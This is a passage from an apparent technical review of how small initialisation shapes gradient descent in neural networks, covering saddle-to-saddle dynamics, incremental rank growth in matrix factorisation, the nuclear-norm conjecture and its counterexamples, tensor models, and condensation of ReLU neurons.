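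Points like these are called embedded fixed points. Zhang and colleagues credit these two constructions to Fukumizu and Amari (2000) and add versions with proportional and linearly dependent neurons. The additions matter because, during training, the network approaches fixed points with zero, proportional or dependent neurons, not plain splits. In linear networks, embedding the best fit of a network too narrow for the task always gives a saddle.

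A linear network that leaves zero with nearly rank-one weights is close to the manifold of effective width one. It therefore behaves almost like a network with a single neuron and approaches that network's best fit. If one neuron is enough to fit the data, training ends there. Otherwise the weights approach a saddle, the loss plateaus, and the weights stay nearly rank-one until another direction has grown.

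Invariance keeps weights on the manifold only if they start exactly on it. Weights that start near it can drift away, and a random start is always near the manifold rather than exactly on it. Zhang and colleagues leave open how close the weights must be to the manifold to reach a saddle on it before they drift away.

### The same function with different ranks

For one special initialisation, the balancedness law gives the exact singular values at the end of training. Varre, Vladarean and colleagues (2023), in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, study regression with *k* outputs and no more training examples than input features, so many linear maps fit the data perfectly. The hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. The first layer starts as an orthogonal matrix scaled by a number *a*, so all its singular values equal *a*. The second layer starts at zero.

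They prove that gradient flow reaches a perfect fit. If σ₁, …, σ_k are the singular values of the learned linear map, the top k singular values of the first layer end at

√(√(σᵢ² + a⁴/4) + a²/2),

and all the others are still equal to a.

The formula follows from balancedness. At the start, the imbalance is a² in every hidden direction that the first layer uses. Because the imbalance is the same in all of these directions, the two layers share their hidden directions throughout training, and each direction reduces to a pair of numbers, p in the first layer and q in the second. The law gives p² − q² = a², and the learned map gives pq = σᵢ. Eliminating q gives p⁴ − a²p² − σᵢ² = 0, and the positive solution for p is the formula above. In a direction that the second layer doesn't use, q is zero, so p remains at a.

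With one output, 100 inputs and σ₁ = 1, the formula gives:

| Starting singular value a | Largest singular value of the first layer | The other 99 | Singular value of the second layer | Stable rank of the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 | 62 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 3 | 0.33 | 99 |

The first layer is effectively rank-one when a = 0.01. When a = 3, it barely changes during training, and most of the learning happens in the second layer.

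Yet all three networks compute the same function. Varre and colleagues prove that, for every a, the learned map is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The starting scale therefore changes the weights from nearly rank-one to nearly full stable rank without affecting how well the network generalises.

This conclusion depends on starting the second layer at zero. The network's output is then zero at first, and the learned map keeps no trace of the random weights. A large random second layer would generally leave such traces in input directions that the training data do not cover. The conclusion also depends on the task. In the matrix-completion experiment of Jacot and colleagues, the initialisation scale changed the learned matrix itself.

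Varre and colleagues also ran the regression numerically, with 5 examples, 10 inputs, 3 outputs and 200 hidden neurons. With a ≈ 0.014, only three singular values of the first layer became large, whereas with a ≈ 1.4 the layer ended with rank 10. Only three singular values also grew from an ordinary Gaussian start, which is close to orthogonal when the hidden layer is much wider than the input.

Gradient flow cannot shrink the 99 small singular values in the example. Noise in the gradients is a separate cause of low rank because it can shrink them.

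Many theorems about linear networks assume exact balance at the start instead. Varre and colleagues point out that this limits the first layer to rank k at any initialisation scale. In such theorems, part of the low rank comes from the assumption rather than training.

### Tanh networks lose the relation

Weights that are low-rank when they escape from zero do not always stay low-rank. The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero, so a two-layer tanh network with tiny weights starts out like a linear network, and its weights become approximately rank-one for the same reason. But tanh neurons do not preserve proportionality once their inputs are large enough to reach the curved part of the function.

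The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights scales each training input by the slope of tanh at the neuron's weighted sum. If one neuron's incoming weights are twice another's, an input that gives the smaller neuron a sum of 0.01 gives the larger one a sum of 0.02. The slopes at those sums are 0.9999 and 0.9996, so the input counts almost equally in both gradients. If all the weights were a hundred times larger, the sums would be 1 and 2, and the slopes would be 0.42 and 0.07. The input would then count about six times as much for the smaller neuron as for the larger one, so the two incoming weight vectors would generally turn in different directions.

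Zhang and colleagues trained a tanh network with 50 hidden neurons and initial weights of standard deviation 10⁻⁶ to imitate a tanh network with two neurons. The first layer was approximately rank-one early in training, but their theory does not cover what happens after the first sharp drop in the loss. Nothing guides the weights towards a saddle of effective width one, and Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks do not generally move from saddle to saddle.

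A small change to the activation restores the staged behaviour. A neuron that outputs z·tanh(z), where z is its weighted input, behaves like z² near zero. One neuron then outgrows the rest, whose weights stay close to zero, and this activation keeps zero weights at zero. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, this network learned in stages. Staged learning depends on whether the activation preserves the particular relation that the early phase creates.

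### Large weights can also start near low rank

If only closeness to an invariant manifold matters, the initial weights should not need to be small. Zhang and colleagues tested this by starting linear networks from large low-rank weights with a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first, with no initial flat stretch, because the weights were far from the saddle at zero. It then went through the same flat stretches and S-shaped drops as when the weights start small.

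Small initial weights are close to every invariant manifold of a linear network, because each of these manifolds contains the all-zero weights. For example, a linear network with three inputs, 100 hidden neurons and three outputs has 600 weights. If they are random with standard deviation 0.001, their overall length, or distance from zero, is about 0.024. Adding the same random weights to a rank-one start of length 10 puts the network far from zero but still within about 0.024 of the rank-one manifold. Without the added random weights, the network could never go beyond rank one. Large weights drawn independently at random are far from all the low-rank manifolds and generally don't produce staged learning.

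When the large starting weights have exactly the rank the task needs, the loss falls exponentially throughout training, and the network still learns a low-rank solution. A smooth exponential loss curve is therefore not a reliable sign of lazy training, although researchers often treat it as one.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that, in architectures capable of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the strength of feature learning depends on how far the initial weights are from the manifolds of low effective width. The conjecture would also cover linear networks with one output whose initial weights are exactly balanced, since those weights lie on the rank-one manifold whatever their scale.

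## How rank grows in steps, and whether rank or a norm is minimised

A linear network that leaves zero with nearly rank-one weights first moves towards the best rank-one fit to the data. If that fit still leaves errors, the loss stalls while a second direction grows from a very small size, then drops again as the network moves towards a rank-two fit. This cycle repeats, raising the rank one step at a time, until the network fits the data. The final matrix often has low rank, but it often has a small norm too, and researchers disagreed about which of the two explains the solution that gradient descent finds.

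The test cases are matrix sensing and matrix completion. In matrix sensing, the training data are weighted sums of the entries of an unknown matrix, and the network's product matrix has to give the same sums. Matrix completion is the special case in which each sum is a single entry. Much of the theory uses a symmetric two-layer model, W = UUᵀ, where U is a square matrix and each column of U acts as a hidden neuron. The eigenvalues of such a W (the factors by which it stretches its eigenvectors) are never negative, so they are also its singular values.

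### Leaving the rank-one fit

Let f(W) be a convex measure of how badly W fits the data. Gradient flow on ½f(UUᵀ) gives

dU/dt = RU, with R = −∇f(W).

For squared error, R contains the remaining errors. If the data include every entry of the target, R is the target minus W. In matrix completion, R holds the errors on the observed entries and zeros elsewhere.

Near zero, R barely changes, so U grows fastest along the top eigenvector of R. As W approaches the best rank-one fit W₁, R again becomes nearly constant, now close to the errors that W₁ leaves. U has stopped growing along the first direction, but its small remainder obeys the same linear equation with the new R, so it grows fastest along the new R's top eigenvector. If R has no positive eigenvalue at W₁, the remainder doesn't grow, and because f is convex, W₁ is the best fit of any rank that the model can represent.

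### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, turn this description into an algorithm, greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start with W = 0 and no columns in U.
2. Compute R and its largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is not positive, stop.
3. Add a column to U, equal to a tiny number times the top eigenvector of R.
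4. Train all the columns of U by gradient descent until they stop changing, then return to step 2.

The algorithm differs from an older method, Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit, in step 4. Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit chooses new directions in the same way but then adjusts only the coefficients of the chosen rank-one pieces. In experiments by Li and colleagues, greedy low-rank learning predicted missing entries better when the target had low rank.

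Suppose the target is the diagonal matrix diag(4, 2, 1), the data include every entry, and f is half the sum of squared errors. At W = 0, f is ½(16 + 4 + 1) = 10.5. The algorithm then runs as follows:

| Phase | R at the start | Direction of the new column | W at the end | f at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | diag(4, 2, 1) | first axis | diag(4, 0, 0) | 2.5 |
| 2 | diag(0, 2, 1) | second axis | diag(4, 2, 0) | 0.5 |
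| 3 | diag(0, 0, 1) | third axis | diag(4, 2, 1) | 0 |

If the last entry of the target were −1, the algorithm would stop after phase 2, because UUᵀ cannot have a negative eigenvalue.

When the full model is trained from U = αI, with no limit on its rank, W stays diagonal and each entry follows the S-shaped curve of the two-weight example. With α = 10⁻⁴, the three entries reach half their targets at t ≈ 2.5, 4.8 and 9.2. At t = 3.5, W is approximately diag(4.00, 0.012, 0.00001), close to the matrix at the end of phase 1. The waiting time for an entry with target μ grows like ln(1/α)/μ, but the rise takes the same time whatever α is. So as α shrinks, the flat stretches lengthen and W comes closer to each matrix in the table.

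The algorithm reproduces the sequence of matrices but not the waiting times. In the full model, all three entries start growing at t = 0, whereas the algorithm adds the second column only after the first has finished. Li and colleagues take this example from earlier work on incremental learning, including *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019), which analyses deeper models in a similar way.

### Which steps have proofs

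Li and colleagues prove that training follows the first phase of the algorithm. Their theorem covers any sufficiently smooth convex f for which the largest eigenvalue of R at zero is positive and strictly larger than the second. As α goes to zero, the path of W, with time measured from the escape, converges to the algorithm's path. Under mild further conditions, if the rank-one matrix at the end of phase 1 minimises f, gradient flow also ends there.

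For the later phases, they prove part of the argument and assume the rest. From a random start, gradient flow has probability zero of ending at a saddle, so it must eventually leave W₁ if W₁ is not a minimum. To show that it leaves along the algorithm's direction, they assume that when W comes close to W₁, a share of the difference W − W₁ lies along the top eigenvector of R, and that this share does not vanish as α goes to zero. They expect this to hold in typical problems, but do not derive it from a random start.

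Jacot and colleagues conjecture more broadly that, for linear networks of any depth with random weights that need not be balanced, the path of the weights converges with probability 1 to a chain of paths between saddles as α goes to zero. The k-th path is one that a network with k neurons per hidden layer could follow, up to a rotation of the hidden layers.

Two obstacles make it hard to extend their theorem on the first path to this conjecture. First, Gaussian initial weights avoid the bad directions at the origin, but training might still carry the weights towards the next saddle along a bad direction. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would solve this, though it would also change the training method. Second, in networks with three or more layers, the second derivatives are all zero at the origin but not at the rank-one saddle. There they are positive along directions that would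 spoil the existing fit, so the analysis of the origin does not carry over directly.

Other proofs cover the full sequence of steps in narrower settings. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) solves the symmetric model exactly for a fully observed target and shows that training learns the target's singular values in decreasing order. The steps are more clearly separated when the initial weights are smaller.

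Matrix sensing is harder because the data do not determine every entry directly. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021) proved that gradient descent from a small random start recovers a low-rank target. The first steps of gradient descent act like a spectral method, which computes the top eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data. Jin and co-workers (2023) then proved that training passes near the best fits of rank 1, 2 and so on until it reaches the target. Both proofs require measurements that nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, a condition called the restricted isometry property. Matrix completion does not satisfy it, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved gives the same data as the zero matrix.

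*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls the question open for the full course of training in deeper networks. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) likewise presents the low-rank bias in underdetermined matrix recovery as something to expect by analogy with diagonal networks.

### The steps in experiments

Jacot and colleagues trained a four-layer linear network of width 100 to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. With variance exponent p = 2, the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. The training loss plateaued three times, first near the saddle at the origin and then near saddles of rank one and rank two. A version of the greedy algorithm for deep networks produced the same sequence of saddles. With a large initialisation scale, the loss did not plateau and the network did not learn the low-rank structure.

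In the 30 × 30 completion experiment described earlier, only networks with p above 1 recovered the missing entries of the rank-one matrix. The training data contained 180 of the 900 entries. A rank-one matrix of this size has only 59 free parameters, so the data leave little freedom if the rank is one, but much more if it can be higher. Wide networks with p below 1 fail because their training acts like gradient descent directly on the entries of A, so an unobserved entry has no gradient and stays at its initial value.

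Li and colleagues compared the whole training path with the greedy path on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, with 30% of its entries observed. They used 20 random starts for each initialisation scale, and the distance between the two paths shrank as the scale decreased. Networks with three or more layers passed much closer to the intermediate fits than two-layer networks did.

They explain this difference for a product that starts at a small multiple of the identity, δI, in a problem that a rank-one matrix can fit. With two layers, the part of the final matrix beyond rank one shrinks as slowly as the leftover at the first escape, so it can be large when the gap is narrow. With three or more layers, this part is at most a constant times δ. Adding layers beyond three doesn't improve the order of this bound, and it helped little in their experiments.

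These results depend on the optimiser as well as the initial weights. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested nine optimisers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from twice as many measurements as the matrix has degrees of freedom. At its best step size, gradient descent had a relative error below 0.3, whereas Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at every step size at which it fitted the data. Adam also found matrices of higher rank. It rescales each weight's gradient separately, so rotating the hidden neurons changes its path but not the loss.

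### The nuclear-norm conjecture

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Finding the matrix of smallest nuclear norm that fits the data is a convex problem, and with enough suitable measurements it recovers a low-rank target exactly. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow on a full-size factorisation converges to the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm as the initial weights shrink to zero. In their experiments, training found solutions with a small nuclear norm even when there were too few measurements to recover the target. The norm was not always the minimum, but Gunasekar and colleagues expected smaller steps and smaller initial weights to remove the gap.

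Diagonal networks show why the conjecture was plausible. Consider non-negative coefficients w_i = u_i², where both layers hold the same weights u_i and all of these start at α. If g_i is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to w_i, then du_i/dt = g_i u_i, which gives

u_i(t) = α exp(∫g_i dt).

Each coefficient stays near zero until its accumulated gradient, ∫g_i dt, reaches about ln(1/α). Let S_i be this integral divided by ln(1/α). As α goes to zero, if the weights stay finite, every S_i ends at or below 1, and S_i = 1 for every coefficient that ends above zero.

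These two facts imply that the final fit w has the smallest possible sum. Each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the vector S is one too. Any two perfect fits give the same outputs on those inputs, and therefore the same value of ΣS_i w_i. For any other non-negative perfect fit w′,

Σw′_i ≥ ΣS_i w′_i = ΣS_i w_i = Σw_i.

In the earlier example, where the data impose 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, the accumulated gradients grow in the ratio 2 to 1. The first reaches the threshold, and its coefficient grows to 1 and fits the data alone, while the second, S₂, stays at ½. The same argument applies to coefficients of either sign, with thresholds at 1 and −1 and the sum of absolute values in place of the sum.

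Pesme and Flammarion (2023) proved that in two-layer diagonal networks, in the limit of vanishing initialisation, gradient flow jumps from saddle to saddle until it reaches the fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. A recursive algorithm gives the saddles and the times of the jumps. A coefficient can return to zero if its S_i falls below the threshold, so the number of nonzero coefficients, which is the rank of the diagonal matrix, need not increase at every step.

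Later work weakened the conditions. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the description of the path to more general starting weights and to deeper networks, where gradient flow minimises a modified sum of absolute values. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) covers gradient descent with finite steps, including steps computed on random batches, and relates the final fit to a weighted sum. The finite steps change the effective initialisation by an amount that vanishes as the step size goes to zero.

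Gunasekar and colleagues proved their conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, and which therefore share a set of eigenvectors. If W starts as a multiple of the identity, it stays diagonal in the basis of those eigenvectors, and the problem reduces to a diagonal network. The nuclear norm of a diagonal matrix is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so the two results agree. When the measurements do not commute, the eigenvectors of W turn during training, so the gradient cannot be accumulated in fixed coordinates.

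### Doubts about the nuclear norm

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the theorem on commuting measurements to any depth. They also ran experiments completing 100 × 100 matrices of ranks 5 and 10, using networks whose random initial weights had standard deviation 0.001. With few observed entries, networks with three or four layers predicted the missing entries much better than two-layer networks. Depth can therefore matter in the general case, even though the theorem implies that it makes no difference when measurements commute.

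They also compared the learned matrices with the fits that had the smallest nuclear norm. With many observed entries, the two nearly coincided at every depth. With few, both two-layer and deeper networks reached fits with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a smooth measure of how many singular values matter. This effect was stronger in the deeper networks. The earlier evidence for the conjecture had come largely from problems with enough data that minimising rank and minimising the nuclear norm gave the same answer.

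Li and colleagues settled the question with a counterexample. Choose a number R₀ greater than 1, and let the data reveal three entries of a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix, together with their mirror images: entry (1, 3) is 1, and entries (1, 4) and (2, 3) are both R₀. Two of the perfect fits are

| | Fit of smallest nuclear norm | Fit that gradient flow finds |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | R₀, 1, 1, R₀ | 1, R₀, 1, R₀ |
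| Row 2 | 1, R₀, R₀, 1 | R₀, R₀², R₀, R₀² |
| Row 3 | 1, R₀, R₀, 1 | 1, R₀, 1, R₀ |
| Row 4 | R₀, 1, 1, R₀ | R₀, R₀², R₀, R₀² |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| Nuclear norm | 4R₀ | 2R₀² + 2 |

With R₀ = 100, the nuclear norms are 400 and 20,002.

Swapping indices 1 and 2 with 3 and 4 leaves the data unchanged, so the first direction to grow has the form (a, b, a, b), and the rank-one path that follows keeps that form. It fits the data when a² = 1 and ab = R₀, so a = 1 and b = R₀. No error remains at the end of phase 1, and by the theorem on the first phase, gradient flow from vanishing initialisation stops there. The initial matrix can be any small matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and has some component along the first direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the general conjecture as false, but notes that low-rank recovery results still hold under the restricted isometry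 property.

### A problem in which every norm diverges

The counterexample rules out the nuclear norm, but not other norms that gradient flow might minimise. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give a single problem that rules out every norm. The data are three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, and every perfect fit has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0) for some x.

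The determinant of such a matrix is −1, so no perfect fit has rank one. But the product of the singular values is then 1, so a large x makes one singular value large and the other small:

| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62, 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10.10, 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.0001 |

Minimising the nuclear norm would give x = 0, whereas favouring low rank would make x as large as possible. Any other norm also goes to infinity as x does, so minimising it would keep x bounded.

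Gradient flow lets x diverge whenever the product matrix A starts with a positive determinant. With balanced layers, the rate of change of each singular value of A is proportional to a power of its size, σ^(2 − 2/L), so it slows to nothing as the singular value nears zero. No singular value reaches zero in finite time, and the determinant therefore never changes sign. It equals A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁, so throughout training

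A₁₁A₂₂ > A₁₂A₂₁.

As the fit improves, A₁₂ and A₂₁ approach 1 and A₂₂ approaches 0. But the product A₁₁A₂₂ must stay above a number close to 1, so A₁₁ grows without bound. For example, when half the sum of squared errors is 0.00005, no observed entry is off by more than 0.01. Then A₁₂A₂₁ is at least 0.98 and A₂₂ is at most 0.01, so A₁₁ is at least 98.

Razin and Cohen prove that every norm of A grows at least in proportion to 1/√ℓ as the loss ℓ shrinks, while the distance from A to the nearest rank-one matrix is at most 3√(2ℓ). The rank-one matrices with rows (1/q², 1) and (1, q²) show how both can happen. As q goes to zero, they fit the data more closely, but their top-left entry grows without bound. At q = 0.1, that entry is 100 and the loss is 0.00005.

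Common random starts have a positive determinant with probability one half, since reversing the sign of a row reverses the sign of the determinant. Making the initial weights smaller does not change these odds. The theorem does not cover starts with a negative determinant. It also assumes balanced layers and describes what happens if the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss does reach zero for two layers whose product starts at αI. In their experiments, gradient descent from both balanced and unbalanced starts behaved as the theory predicts, and the effect was stronger with three or more layers.

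x diverges only in the extreme case where the last observed entry is exactly 0. If that entry is 0.01, a perfect fit has determinant 0.01x − 1. This cannot be negative if the determinant started positive, so x must be at least 100, whereas the smallest nuclear norm would still require an x close to zero. The finite case matters because the original conjecture presupposes that training converges to a finite matrix. When x diverges, no such limit exists, so the example with 0 defeats the idea that training minimises a norm without formally contradicting the conjecture.

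### Gradient flow does not always minimise rank

Razin and Cohen suggest that minimising rank may be a more useful description than minimising a norm, but this also fails as a general rule. Suppose the data for the symmetric model include only the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, 2 and 1. The perfect fits have rows (2, x) and (x, 1), with x between −√2 and √2. All of them have nuclear norm 3, but only the two with x = ±√2 have rank one.

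Here R is always diagonal, so dU/dt = RU multiplies each row of U by its own factor and never changes the angle between the two rows. The final x is √2 times the cosine of that angle. Training from U = αI ends at diag(2, 1), which has rank 2, however small α is. A random start of any scale also gives rank 2 with probability 1, because the final rank is 1 only if the rows start parallel.

Greedy low-rank learning also returns diag(2, 1). Its first column converges to (√2, 0), where the gradient is zero, although the single column (√2, 1) would fit both diagonal entries. The algorithm raises the rank when it stops improving at the current one, so it can miss a lower-rank fit. Arora and colleagues construct related cases for matrices of size 3 × 3 and larger, where gradient flow minimises the nuclear norm but not the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values for any p between 0 and 1. This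 sum approaches the rank as p goes to zero.

The accounts agree when the data identify the low-rank target well enough that minimising the nuclear norm, minimising rank and greedy low-rank learning all recover it. With fewer data, whether rank or a norm is minimised depends on the measurements. Greedy low-rank learning predicts the rank-one solution of the 4 × 4 problem, unlike minimising the nuclear norm. It also predicts the correct rank in the two-entry problem, where minimising rank fails to do so. It does not fully determine the solution, however, because the final x in the two-entry problem depends on the random start.

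### In tensor models, the greedy choice becomes a matching

In tensor models, rank also grows in steps, but a different rule determines which component is learned next. Yarotsky and colleagues study a target that is a sum of rank-one components, perpendicular to one another along every index. Their model is a sum of rank-one terms, called atoms, each a product of one trainable vector per index. They prove what the entire path of gradient flow from random Gaussian weights converges to as α goes to zero.

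The random start matters more here because of how small weights grow. For a three-index tensor, suppose an atom's three coordinates along a component of strength λ all start at αg, where g is a random number. While they are small, each coordinate x obeys dx/dt = λx², so it becomes large at about t = 1/(αλg). This takes 0.67/α for a component of strength 1.5 with g = 1, but 0.5/α for one of strength 1 with g = 2, so the weaker component becomes large first at every α.

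In the matrix case, the equation is dx/dt = λx, and the corresponding times are ln(1/(αg))/λ. At α = 0.001 they are 4.6 for the stronger component and 6.2 for the weaker one, and the gap widens as α shrinks. The random factor g only adds a constant to the logarithm, so the strengths determine the order as α approaches zero.

In the tensor model, each pair of an atom and a component has its own clock, the time at which the pair would become large if nothing else interfered, measured in units of 1/α for three indices. Gradient flow processes the clocks from earliest to latest. A pair becomes active only if its atom is still unused and no other atom has learned its component. Suppose two atoms and two components have these clocks:

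| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atom A | 3 | 5 |
| Atom B | 4 | 9 |

Atom A learns component 1 at time 3. Atom B would have learned the same component at time 4, but by then no error remains there to drive its growth. Atom A would have learned component 2 at time 5, but atom A is already in use, so component 2 is not learned until time 9, by atom B. With α = 0.001, the loss drops sharply at about t = 3,000 and t = 9,000 and stays flat in between.

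Computer scientists call this procedure greedy matching, because it pairs off two sets by always taking the earliest pair still available. Each accepted pair adds one rank-one component, so the rank still grows in steps of one. If there are at least as many atoms as components, the model eventually learns the whole target. With fewer atoms, it learns only one component per atom, and these may not be the strongest.

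Addition modulo n fits this framework. Its table of answers is a three-index tensor with a 1 where x + y = z modulo n and a 0 elsewhere. A Fourier transform splits this tensor into n components of equal strength, so with complex weights the random initialisation alone determines the order of learning. Each learned component removes 1/n of the initial loss. With real weights, most components come in linked pairs that the theorem does not cover, and Yarotsky and colleagues only conjecture that gradient flow learns them in several interleaved stages.

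## Two-layer ReLU networks: neurons align in a few directions

In the linear models so far, the same matrix of errors determines how every neuron grows. A ReLU neuron outputs zero, and has zero gradient, on any input that gives it a negative weighted sum, so it learns only from the inputs on which it is active. Neurons that are active on different inputs can therefore grow in different directions. When the initial weights are small, there are usually only a few such directions, and they depend on the data.

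### Directions settle while the weights are still tiny

Take a network with one output, f(x) = Σ v_j ReLU(u_j · x), and let the loss be half the average squared error over n examples (x_i, y_i). Under gradient flow, a neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v follows

du/dt = vD and dv/dt = u · D, with D = (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) x_i.

The sum runs over the inputs on which the neuron is active, those with u · x_i > 0. While all the weights are tiny, f(x_i) is close to zero, so D is approximately (1/n) Σ y_i x_i. This is the label-weighted average of the inputs, counting those on which the neuron is inactive as zero. It depends on the neuron's direction, but not on its length or on the other neurons.

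*Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) gave the first account of how neurons align. It divides the possible directions into sectors, one for each set of active inputs. D is constant within a sector, so u changes only parallel to D. The part of u perpendicular to D keeps its initial size, of order α, while the parallel part and v grow like e^(|D|t), as in the two-weight example. A neuron with positive v therefore turns towards D, and one with negative v turns towards −D.

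As in linear networks, the neuron's direction settles while the loss is still flat. Its weight vector comes within 1° of the target direction once the parallel component is 57 times the perpendicular component. If α is 10⁻⁶, the weight vector is still shorter than 10⁻⁴ at that point.

The balancedness law for ReLU neurons keeps v² − |u|² constant, so v cannot change sign if |v| starts at least as large as |u|. Each neuron then keeps turning either towards D or away from it.

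A turning neuron may cross into another sector, where D is different. Where it finally stops depends on the function

G(û) = (1/n) Σ y_i ReLU(û · x_i),

which takes a unit vector û. Neurons with positive v climb G and neurons with negative v descend it, so they come to rest at its local maxima and minima. Maennel and colleagues call these directions extremal. The interior of a sector contains one only if D or −D itself points into that sector, and many sectors contain none.

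### Three points in the plane

Let the inputs be A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 1), both with label 2, and C = (−2, 1) with label −1. A neuron is active on an input if the angle between them is less than 90°, which gives six sectors. Angles run anticlockwise from the horizontal axis:

| Angle of the neuron | Active on | 3D | If v is positive | If v is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90° to −45° | A | (2, 0) | turns anticlockwise | turns clockwise and dies |
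| −45° to 63° | A, B | (4, 2) | settles at 27° | turns away from 27° |
| 63° to 90° | A, B, C | (6, 1) | turns clockwise | turns anticlockwise |
| 90° to 135° | B, C | (4, 1) | turns clockwise | turns anticlockwise |
| 135° to 243° | C | (2, −1) | turns away from 153° | settles at 153° |
| 243° to 270° | none | (0, 0) | never moves | never moves |

A neuron dies when it becomes inactive on every training input. Its gradient is then zero, so its weights stop changing. All the other neurons end up in one of two directions, (2, 1) if v is positive and (−2, 1) if v is negative. If each neuron starts with |v| = |u| and a random direction, about 68% of those with positive v and 60% of those with negative v survive.

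Suppose a neuron with positive v starts at 60° with length 10⁻⁶. It is within 1° of the direction (2, 1) at t ≈ 2.4, when its length has grown only 32-fold, and it reaches length 1 at t ≈ 9.3. The negative neurons take about twice as long because they grow half as fast: |D| is 0.75 in their sector and 1.49 in the positive neurons' sector.

These early directions need not be the final ones. The positive neurons are active on both A and B, and on those two inputs they act as a linear network. The only linear map that gives 2 for both is 2x₁ (where x₁ is the first coordinate), so the group turns from 27° to 0° as it grows. The negative neurons already point along C and only have to lengthen. The network ends at

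f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁) − 0.2 ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁),

whether it has two surviving neurons or two thousand, as long as each group has at least one.

### Shared directions and rank

This gathering of neurons is called condensation, which Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) define in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* as the tendency of neurons in one layer to form groups with similar outputs. For ReLU neurons with the same inputs, this means the weight vectors in each group point the same way.

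If the neurons share k directions, every row of the weight matrix is a multiple of one of k vectors, so the matrix has rank at most k. Dead neurons still point in random directions, but they stay at size α and add only tiny singular values.

A weight matrix can have low rank even if its neurons all point in different directions. For example, if 100 neurons receive 50 inputs and their weight vectors are spread evenly around a circle in a single plane, the matrix has rank 2. We can reduce a condensed ReLU network with k groups to k neurons without changing its function, but we generally cannot merge the 100 neurons on the circle this way.

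Rank can also be smaller than the number of groups, since two groups with opposite directions span only one dimension. The three-point network is close to this case. Its two final directions are 153° apart, and the positive group is stronger. If |v| = |u| for every neuron, the first layer has rank 2 but a stable rank of only 1.03. Removing the weaker singular direction still changes the outputs on A, B and C from 2, 2 and −1 to about 1.99, 1.83 and −0.86.

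The number of groups can grow during training. Xu and colleagues trained 100 ReLU neurons, initialised with variance width^(−4), on a target made of four ReLU functions. The neurons first gathered in a few directions, then spread into more directions as the fit improved.

### How small the weights have to be

Maennel and colleagues prove that, for a given dataset and almost every random draw, the learned function converges to one of finitely many functions as the initialisation scale goes to zero. The set of possible functions does not depend on the network's width. For K inputs on a line, each function has at most 2K + 1 kinks. Their analysis does not give how small α must be for the limit to be a good description.

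Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove a version for finite α in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*. They draw initial weights of size α/√width and assume generic data for which G has no saddle points. If α is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width, then after a time proportional to ln(1/α), nearly every neuron is either dead or aligned with an extremal direction. At that time the weights are still small, and the alignment error is at most a constant times a positive power of α. The theorem excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite to the direction they should turn to, because these turn arbitrarily slowly at first.

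There is no good general estimate of the number of extremal directions. Each sector contains at most one, and the number of sectors can grow like n^d for n inputs in d dimensions. But Boursier and Flammarion note that the datasets for which researchers have followed training to the end have only one or two extremal directions, except for one XOR-type problem with four. They also construct data on which the neurons align in too few directions to fit the labels, so training ends without a perfect fit.

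In *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) map how the training regime of very wide networks depends on how fast the initial weights shrink as the width grows. For a fixed dataset, they measure how far the first-layer weights move relative to their initial norm as the width goes to infinity. This relative change tends to zero in the linear regime (lazy training) and to infinity in the condensed regime. The critical regime is the boundary between them.

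Their two coordinates translate into a variance exponent for each layer, p₁ for the first and p₂ for the second. The network is in the condensed regime if p₁ and the average of p₁ and p₂ are both above 1, and in the linear regime if either is below 1. The initial length of the first layer is proportional to width^((1−p₁)/2), which shrinks only if p₁ exceeds 1. Some common choices fall as follows:

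| Initialisation | p₁ | p₂ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, He | 0 | 1 | linear |
| Output scaled by width^(−1/2) | ½ | ½ | linear |
| Xavier | 1 | 1 | critical |
| Output scaled by 1/width (mean-field) | 1 | 1 | critical |
| Both variances equal to width^(−2) | 2 | 2 | condensed |

For the scaled outputs, the table's entries include half of the scaling in each layer, which changes only the speed of training. If both layers have the same exponent p, the boundary is at p = 1, where Jacot and colleagues also place it for linear networks. None of the standard schemes in the table reaches the condensed regime in this limit.

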